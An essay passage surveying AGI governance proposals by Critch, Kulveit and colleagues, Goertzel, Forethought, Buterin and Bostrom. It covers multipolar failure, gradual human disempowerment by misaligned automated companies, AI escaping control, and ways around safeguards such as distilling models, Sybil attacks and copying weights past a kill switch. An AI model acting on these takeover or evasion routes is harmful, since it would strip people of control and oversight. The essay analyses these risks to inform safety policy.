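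It is difficult to get people to use such systems. Peterson and colleagues estimate that companies rarely adopt software protection that reduces performance by even 3%, and a trustworthy processor could cost ten times as much as an ordinary one. A proof about software also assumes that the chip works as designed, and a manufacturer could have hidden a weakness in it. Peterson and colleagues expected that after a major attack people would spend more on familiar methods that don't work. The backlog of unrepaired flaws in 2026 suggests they were right to worry. AIs would therefore have to start keeping one another in check while attacking is often easier than repairing.

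A balance can also fail without any AI trying to upset it. Bostrom's example was the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Simple trading programs reacting to one another were part of the cause. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a military version. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each tries to deter the other by promising total retaliation if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, which starts a war that kills everyone. Critch points out that putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't help if they have orders to act on what the system reports.

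Bostrom suggested that if having many AIs helped people keep control, it might be better for a single developer to build them all, because it could make sure they were equally capable. So even if AIs would keep one another in check, that would not necessarily favor decentralized development. But a single developer would have little reason to give some of its AIs goals that conflict with its own, and its AIs would probably be more alike than those of several companies. Bostrom judged the overall effect of openness on the diversity of AIs ambiguous, because openness would probably increase the number of developers but also make their designs more similar.

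### Disasters that no AI starts

Mutual restraint is a defense against aggression, but most of Critch's essay describes a kind of multipolar failure in which many independent AIs ruin the world without any of them attacking it.

In his story, companies adopt software that manages staff and negotiates deals better than people can, and those that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another, until a network of them can run without human workers. The network sells people plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and competition law finds no harm because prices are low. Eventually people realize that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies for food and power and can't shut them down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, which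 machines don't need.

Critch then changes the details, but the result is the same each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow so fast that the stricter ones must relax theirs or become insignificant. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever person, company or AI carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep going and that person soon catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member.

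In this scenario, Peterson and colleagues' mechanism works and people still die. The companies are well defended, no AI dominates, and every trade is voluntary. But the trades harm people who aren't part of them, and no single company can prevent this by behaving better, because its rivals would take its business.

One good objection to Critch's story is that a fully automated company whose AI did what its owners wanted could join the same network, produce just as efficiently, and still spend its profits on its owners. If most companies were like that, their owners would be enormously rich and would presumably oppose production that used up their oxygen. The story therefore needs some misalignment. In Critch's version, the companies' real goals formed early in training and nobody fully understands them. Competition leads people to deploy these systems before understanding them and prevents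 people from withdrawing them afterward. If alignment were reliable, the remaining danger would be ordinary pollution on a vast scale, and governments have sometimes managed to control pollution.

Critch accepts that making each AI care about human survival would help, but he thinks people also need to weaken competitive pressure and build ways for companies to cooperate. Adding more competitors would do neither. Bostrom noted that similar pressure could harm digital workers if AIs turn out to have welfare. Owners would keep copying them until running one more cost as much as it earned, and any country that protected them would lose business to countries that didn't.

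### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future even if AI improves only gradually and no AI seizes power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work and money. AI could end that dependence for companies as well as governments, since companies that sell mostly to other AI companies need human customers less.

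The losses can reinforce one another. Companies with more money can buy more political influence, and governments that depend on those companies will be slower to regulate them. Meanwhile, AI-made news and entertainment shape what people think of both. Each step may look reasonable to whoever takes it, because a business that replaces its accountants with AI saves money and a ministry that automates its paperwork serves the public faster. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

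This argument has not been tested directly, because AIs have not yet replaced most people in any large economy. It also seems to underestimate how much people could do early on. Voters will still have power during the change, and they could use it to tax automated companies, reserve some decisions for people or slow the process down. It is uncertain whether they would, since each step brings immediate benefits, while the loss of influence comes later. Decentralization does not obviously help, because competition creates the pressure to replace people. Decentralization might even make it harder to decide collectively to slow down, as the models of racing suggest.

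Peterson and colleagues saw a version of this problem. They admit that civilization serves people only as long as they have skills or capital to offer in exchange, and that AGI would make human skills nearly worthless. Their remedy is Drexler's idea of an Inheritance Day. On a chosen date, everyone alive would receive an equal, tradeable share of the resources of space. Because those resources are unclaimed, nobody would have to give up anything they already own. Most of each share would stay in a trust that paid out gradually, since few people have experience managing such wealth.

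Owning capital would keep people rich more reliably than it would keep them influential. In a hypothetical case, people own half the world's capital, and AI companies that belong to nobody own the other half. All capital earns 30% a year. The companies reinvest everything, while people spend a tenth of their returns and reinvest the rest. After fifty years, people are more than 100,000 times richer, but their share of capital has fallen from 50% to about 24%. It would keep falling until people spent less or the companies grew more slowly. People's wealth and remaining influence would both depend on someone enforcing their claims to resources in space, which the AI companies would be much better able to reach.

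## Proposals that make the answer depend on conditions

Whether one developer or a hundred build AGI, there might be nobody able to enforce people's claims on the resources of space. Several writers have therefore stopped arguing for a particular number of developers and instead propose arrangements that would make AGI safer under certain conditions, such as governments being able to find the computers it runs on, or a stolen copy being much weaker than the original.

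### Goertzel's seven hinges

Goertzel returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each described how they hoped to avoid catastrophe once AI systems start building their own successors. Anthropic wanted companies in several countries to be able to pause together and verify that the others had stopped. OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and defenses to improve faster than attacks. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, replied that neither the speed of development nor the number of developers has a fixed effect on safety. The effect depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges:

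| Hinge | The question | What Goertzel expects from his own network |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does the first AGI need a giant cluster that governments can find? | No, it runs on ordinary, scattered machines |
| Observability | Can people tell what the system is doing and whether it has rewritten itself? | People can read its reasoning steps |
| Takeoff | Does self-improvement speed up gradually or suddenly? | Nobody knows, but people can watch the gains as they happen |
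| Forkability | Can someone split off a copy and run it alone? | A copy loses the shared knowledge that made it powerful |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network stay ahead of a breakaway group? | Yes, because each new participant improves it |
| Offense-defense | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more? | Many independent people watch for attacks and repair damage |
| Stewardship | Are the people in charge both well-meaning and competent? | The participants govern it together, within constitutional limits |

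Governments can choose whether to restrict AGI or let it spread only if it needs a giant cluster, which serves as a chokepoint. If it runs on ordinary machines, it will spread whatever they decide. The greatest danger depends on forkability, meaning whether someone can run a useful copy alone. If they can, it is the worst person who has a copy, as with Dr. Amoral. Otherwise, it is bad governance of the shared system.

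Goertzel thinks a shared network whose reasoning people can inspect would avoid the problems of both closed laboratories and published weights. In his view, a closed laboratory serves its shareholders or its state, and outsiders cannot see what its system is doing. Published weights are no easier to understand, and anyone can remove their safeguards. He requires only that the network never destroy or terribly harm humanity, which he considers a much easier target than sharing human values in every respect.

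His argument about the chokepoint is partly circular. He says the chokepoint is gone because Hyperon, the AGI framework he is building, does not need giant clusters. But he also says that Hyperon does not yet outperform the big companies' models, although he expects it to soon. Frontier training still takes place in large data centers, and training over the internet has used about a thousandth as much computing power. If Hyperon works as he hopes, its success will remove the chokepoint. Someone deciding whether to support the project should count that loss as a downside of the project, not as something that has already happened.

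Observability is the most attractive part of the plan, but it may be weaker than he suggests. Hyperon combines logical reasoning, which people can read step by step, with neural networks, which they mostly cannot read. People may also lack the time to read even the readable records. METR needed AI to read most of the records of the Hugging Face attack, and a worldwide network would produce far more.

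Goertzel concedes three weaknesses. First, defenders need to be good at detecting and containing attacks in every dangerous field, while a defector needs an advantage in only one. He imagines terrorists using an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network to make a biological weapon, hiding in a bunker for a month and then ruling the survivors. Second, a rich adversary such as a state might replicate the network's advantage. Third, the participants with the largest stakes could take control of the network's governance. He calls preventing this a design goal that nobody has yet reached.

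He answers the first concession by arguing that secrecy would not reliably stop the terrorists either, because of spying and reverse engineering. He allows exceptions if AGI always needs huge facilities or if a global surveillance state exists. He and Pitt made the same point about secrecy in 2012, and the same reply applies, which is that a stolen design usually reaches far fewer people than a published one.

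### Whether a network can be hard to copy

The plan depends most on whether people can fork the system, meaning copy it and run it independently. In his first essay, Goertzel relied on the advantages of belonging to the network to discourage this. Wikipedia has similar protection. Anyone may copy all its articles, but most editors stay with the original, so copies go out of date. This works well against a commercial rival but does little against someone who wants to misuse what the articles already contain, because a copy includes everything written before it was made.

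In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel tries to close this gap with cryptography. He wants to protect Hyperon's controller, the part that decides which reasoning step to take next, and he expects it to become much better by combining lessons from many fields. The network would never store the controller in one place. It would use secret sharing to split it into pieces that are useless separately.

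A secret of 7, for example, can be split into three pieces, 42, 81 and 84. The first two are random, and the third is chosen so that the last two digits of the total, 207, give the secret. Three people hold one piece each. Any two of them together learn nothing, because the missing piece could make the secret any number from 0 to 99. The holders can also calculate with secrets that none of them has seen. If each adds their piece of one secret to their piece of another, the three results combine in the same way to give the sum of the two secrets. Cryptographers call this secure multiparty computation. It is slow, so Goertzel would use it only for the controller's most valuable decisions and leave the rest of the system unencrypted.

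Under Goertzel's proposal, a thief would find no complete controller to steal. The goal is that the network may exceed the level of capability at which an AI could cause a catastrophe, but the best system anyone can extract from it must stay below that level.

This condition is hard to maintain while the network improves. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous at a capability of 100, the network's capability has just reached 100 and doubles every year, and a thief can always extract a system 5% as capable. The stolen system reaches 100 when the network reaches 2,000, a little over four years later. If the thief can extract 25%, it takes two years. Making a network hard to copy therefore delays the point at which a stolen system becomes dangerous, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly the network's capability grows.

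Goertzel names several ways around the protection:

- An attacker can train an imitation on the network's answers. Chinese developers already learn from American models in this way without having their weights. Goertzel hopes to limit the damage by restricting and monitoring queries, and by making the controller depend on information that keeps changing.
- An attacker can create many false participants and outvote the real ones.
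- One carelessly written log could reveal the controller.
- Authorized participants can simply ask the network to do something terrible.
- The network has little protection at first, before it has accumulated much that a thief would lack.

Shared software is another danger. Suppose 100 machines hold the pieces and at least 51 must cooperate. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each machine, the chance of getting at least 51 is practically zero. But if 60 of the machines run the same program, and that program has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that lets the attacker in, the chance of getting at least 51 rises to about 5%.

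The encryption also conflicts with the promise of observability, because nobody could read the complete controller, the part of the system most worth inspecting. Goertzel proposes audits and proofs that disclose selected facts about it, but these would reveal much less than open inspection. The design does, however, allow the controller to be stopped. If 51 of 100 machines must cooperate, any 50 can stop it by refusing, though the unencrypted parts could continue in a weaker form.

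He says the mathematics has only just begun. A network can probably be harder to copy than a file of weights, but nobody has shown that an AGI can be built so that every copy loses its dangerous abilities. The rest of the protection hardly matters if a copy keeps enough knowledge to design one pathogen.

### One Western project or several

Goertzel compares designs that mostly do not exist yet. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the more immediate choice of whether Western governments should merge their AGI companies, and compares the effects on racing, security and power.

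A merger would end racing between Western companies, although teams inside the merged project might still compete. But regulation could also slow down separate companies, and competition helps safety in some ways. Rivals look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

The effect of a merger on the race with China is unclear. Pooling Western computing power could increase the American lead, which would leave more time to pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China might also find it politically hard to stop when stopping mattered most.

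The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. If each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 41%, compared with 10% for a single project with the same security. But a single project would attract more determined attacks, and they might start earlier, before its defenses were ready. Forethought suggests that merging is more likely to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive to try.

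The effect on power is clearer. A project without Western competitors would not need to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have worse ones. Fewer outside experts could discover a secret loyalty in its AI. The project would also work more closely with the US government, partly because the president has limited time. Its founders could require it to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But a project that had become very powerful could drop this rule, whereas a company with rivals loses customers if it stops selling its best products.

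Forethought concludes that merging is probably bad on balance because of this concentration of power, but stresses that it is very unsure whether the overall effect is good or bad. The conclusion depends heavily on its researchers' estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which is lower than many others' estimates. Suppose merging would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth and add two percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 8% would expect merging to lower it by only 0.8 points, less than the added risk of dictatorship, while someone who puts it at 40% would expect a reduction of 4 points, which is more than the added risk.

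Their preference for several projects also relies on governments regulating the companies well, even though they doubt that a government would keep a single project accountable. They admit that the same government would probably do both well or both badly. In November 2026, two years after they published the analysis, Amodei was still asking for a federal law to pace the companies. The lack of such a law weakens the case for several projects, but it gives no reason to think that the same government would restrain a project of its own.

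Forethought sees larger differences between good and bad versions of each arrangement than between having one project and having several. A single project could be limited to safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, and required to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Several projects could need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. These arrangements would be quite similar, since both have a central check on the most dangerous step and many companies selling the results. Forethought also suggests making the leading company sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best, which would limit its lead without making any weights public.

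Such rules would have to be in place before a fast takeoff. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an intelligence explosion in which the first project could quickly automate the economy, build an army and stop everyone else from catching up. The project could then choose whether to hand power back to others.

### Technologies that make defense easier

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focuses on which technologies are developed rather than on how many AGI projects there are. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) develops a philosophy he first set out in a 2023 essay. The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect better than they destroy and that do not require handing more power to a central authority.

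He thinks the two aims belong together because small, free communities can survive when defense is easy, as in Switzerland. When attack is easy, he argues, people fight until the strongest rules or accept a protector who never leaves. He therefore criticizes enthusiasts for decentralized AI who ignore defense. In his view, they may prevent a single dictatorship, but they have no answer to the constant danger of catastrophe or to AI systems taking power from people in general.

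As an example, he imagines a new virus in 2042. Monitoring wastewater and social media has helped catch earlier outbreaks, and now pocket devices detect the virus in a breath. Most buildings filter their air, and public instructions let any modern medical facility make a vaccine within weeks. About 60% of people wear a mask or stay home when their device tells them to, and the epidemic ends in two months.

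Whether this works depends partly on how much the advice reduces transmission. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters halve that to 1.5. If 60% of people follow the advice and this stops them from infecting anyone, the number falls to 0.6 and the epidemic dies out. If following the advice only halves the number of people they infect, it falls to 1.05 and the epidemic keeps growing slowly. Even then, the filters would give people much more time to make vaccines.

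Buterin's d/acc approach also helps against an AI that has escaped control, since such an AI would probably have to hack computers, release a disease or manipulate people. An air filter works equally well whether a terrorist or an AI released the virus. This makes d/acc useful with almost any number of developers, an advantage missing from plans that need the strongest AIs to remain loyal. The approach does less against the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which involves no attack.

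He found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They argued that AGI may be only a few years away and superintelligence a few years after that, while good air filtration and secure computers everywhere could take decades. In that case, speeding up the good technologies would not be enough, and governments would have to slow the dangerous ones.

He accepted much of this and proposed two measures. One is legal liability for harm caused by AI. Users would bear most of it because they decide what the system does, but developers and companies that offer AI as a service would also be liable, because many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He also suggested holding the owners of any equipment an AI takes over liable, which would give hospitals and laboratories a strong reason to secure their machines. However, liability could help only before an extinction, because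 nobody could sue afterward.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips, though not consumer ones, would contain a component that stops them unless they receive weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one without military ties. The signatures would work for all the chips or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. This matters to Buterin because he thinks armies are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe.

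The size of the cut fits the length of the pause fairly well. Computing power used in frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year, so a tenfold cut would set developers back about 1.4 years and a hundredfold cut about 2.9. Better algorithms would shorten these delays, and defenders would lose the use of most AI as well.

It is odd that an advocate of decentralization would let any one of three institutions switch off nearly all the world's AI. Buterin would reply that a power to stop everyone equally is safer than a power to let one side continue, and he has a point, because the signers could not use the system to build an AGI that only they have. But they could still use the threat of a shutdown as blackmail once the economy depended on AI. The pause also requires AGI to run on industrial hardware, a chokepoint that Goertzel hopes to remove, so the two men's projects conflict.

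Buterin calls both measures temporary. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. The rest of the plan therefore depends on people using those years to build defenses, many of which are hard to sell because they benefit everyone. Much of his essay covers ways to fund them, such as using AI models to extend the judgments of panels of jurors to thousands of projects. None of these funding methods has yet paid for anything on the scale of filtering the air in a country's buildings.

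### Resilience or nonproliferation

Other writers have argued over how much effort should go into keeping dangerous AI scarce. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) models its proposal on the treaty that limits nuclear weapons. Governments would make sure AI chips go only to legitimate users, protect model weights and sensitive research from theft, and require safeguards in the systems people use. Great powers would also deter one another by threatening sabotage.

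In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued instead for prioritizing resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to adopt new tools. They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling. They also think it would make everyone dependent on a few companies, so that one flaw could affect everyone, and leave society unprepared when the technology leaked anyway.

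They would put most defenses where an attack reaches its target. A model cannot distinguish a salesman's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but the recipient's email provider can see that a million people got the same message with a link to a fake bank. The provider's filter works whichever model wrote the email, including one run at home.

This argument is convincing for fraud and many cyberattacks, because society can recover from repeated attacks and learn from each one. It is much less convincing for a harm that people could not survive even once. The prediction of slow adoption also applies poorly to misuse. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because of regulation, liability and staff training, none of which delays criminals much.

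*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) offers a way to decide between the two policies case by case. Restricting access makes more sense when other defenses work poorly, when the harm would be large, and when the restriction can be narrow. Nuclear weapons fit the first two conditions because missile defense is difficult and may make confrontation more likely. Fraudulent email fits none of them well. Engineered pathogens clearly fit the first two, and the third if developers can leave out or block the relevant knowledge without making a model useless for other purposes.

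Restriction may not last even where it makes sense. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) quotes the view that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost less than $1 million in five years. The paper considers the vulnerable world Bostrom describes unlikely and expects immense benefits from the spread of AI, but warns that societies that rush into it without safeguards or resilience might endanger themselves. Nonproliferation and resilience can therefore work together, since a temporary restriction helps mainly if people use the time to prepare.

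The effect of decentralization also depends on what governments restrict. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends regulating dual-use technology, for example by monitoring the equipment people use to engineer organisms. An AI trying to release a pathogen would need that equipment, as would a terrorist using an open model. Governments could then leave more AI open, because laboratory work would be the limiting step. This approach depends on the equipment remaining expensive and easy to recognize. It also needs laws, and the paper notes that it is unclear whether any recent proposals on biological risk have enough political support.

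### Owning AGI jointly

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that ordinary corporations build AGI under government rules and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. This arrangement is much less drastic than the singleton Bostrom set out the case for in earlier papers. In his main example, an American company sells shares to anyone, including the citizens and governments of rival countries, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. Charities and national investment funds own some of the company. The United States can still regulate the company or halt its work, but promises not to seize it.

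Rivals who own part of the company lose less if it wins, so they would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it, and influential people everywhere would want to protect it from seizure. In the 2013 race model, shared ownership amounts to lower enmity. With two teams that know each other's capability and μ = 1, lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the risk of disaster from 42% to 23%.

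Shares probably could not halve the enmity between great powers, because much of it concerns security. A Chinese fund with 10% of the profits would not protect China from an American army equipped with AGI. Bostrom agrees that rivals would keep their own projects for now, and claims only that they might pursue them less urgently. He adds that even great powers might step back from racing if it became overwhelmingly clear that it was likely to kill everyone.

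He also argues that his model is fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares their inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has an equal share, to 1, where one person has everything. Share ownership around the world scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, and an American project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. The improvement is modest, and poor countries would have very little influence under either model.

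Bostrom's proposal depends on investors' property rights surviving when an AGI company is worth more than everything else. He acknowledges that a government would be tempted to seize the company, especially if people blamed it for mass unemployment. He suggests treaties, data centers in several countries, and a switch that turns the data centers off unless enough countries keep sending a signed message. The switch is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't need a court or an honest official. But it protects investors only until somebody copies the weights to a computer without a switch, and every foreign data center is another place to steal the weights from. If AGI has replaced the people who enforce the law, the other measures would offer little protection against whoever commands it.

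Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. Several would compete and hold down prices, but a single company could pause more safely. Under the single-company version, governments might restrict its competitors' access to chips or let it buy those competitors. Ownership could then be spread across the world while development became a monopoly.

Bostrom compares his model with government-run international projects. A project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, would be fairer than an American one, but its staff would come from many countries and secrets would be hard to keep. Intelsat, another precedent, built a worldwide satellite network and gave member countries votes roughly in proportion to their investment. The Soviet Union responded by building a rival network with its allies. Bostrom concludes that none of these models would prevent competing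 projects by itself.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively prefers an international project to regulated private companies, because a monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment, though it could also concentrate power and reduce innovation. It prefers a coalition to a project led by the United Nations. A UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but it would be harder to create and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. Support for a coalition is compatible with Forethought's doubts about a single Western project only if the member countries can restrain one another.

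Bostrom says that he does not hold his proposal with great conviction and that it is close to how companies already work. Its practical advantage is that governments could therefore adopt it quickly while they negotiated something better. He intends it mainly for the period before full superintelligence. If takeoff is fast, he expects regulation to fall behind, so the outcome would depend more on the values and competence of the individuals in key positions. Shareholders would help choose some of them, but his example allows for founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. If those were 1% of all shares and every other share had one vote, the founders would control about 91% of the votes.
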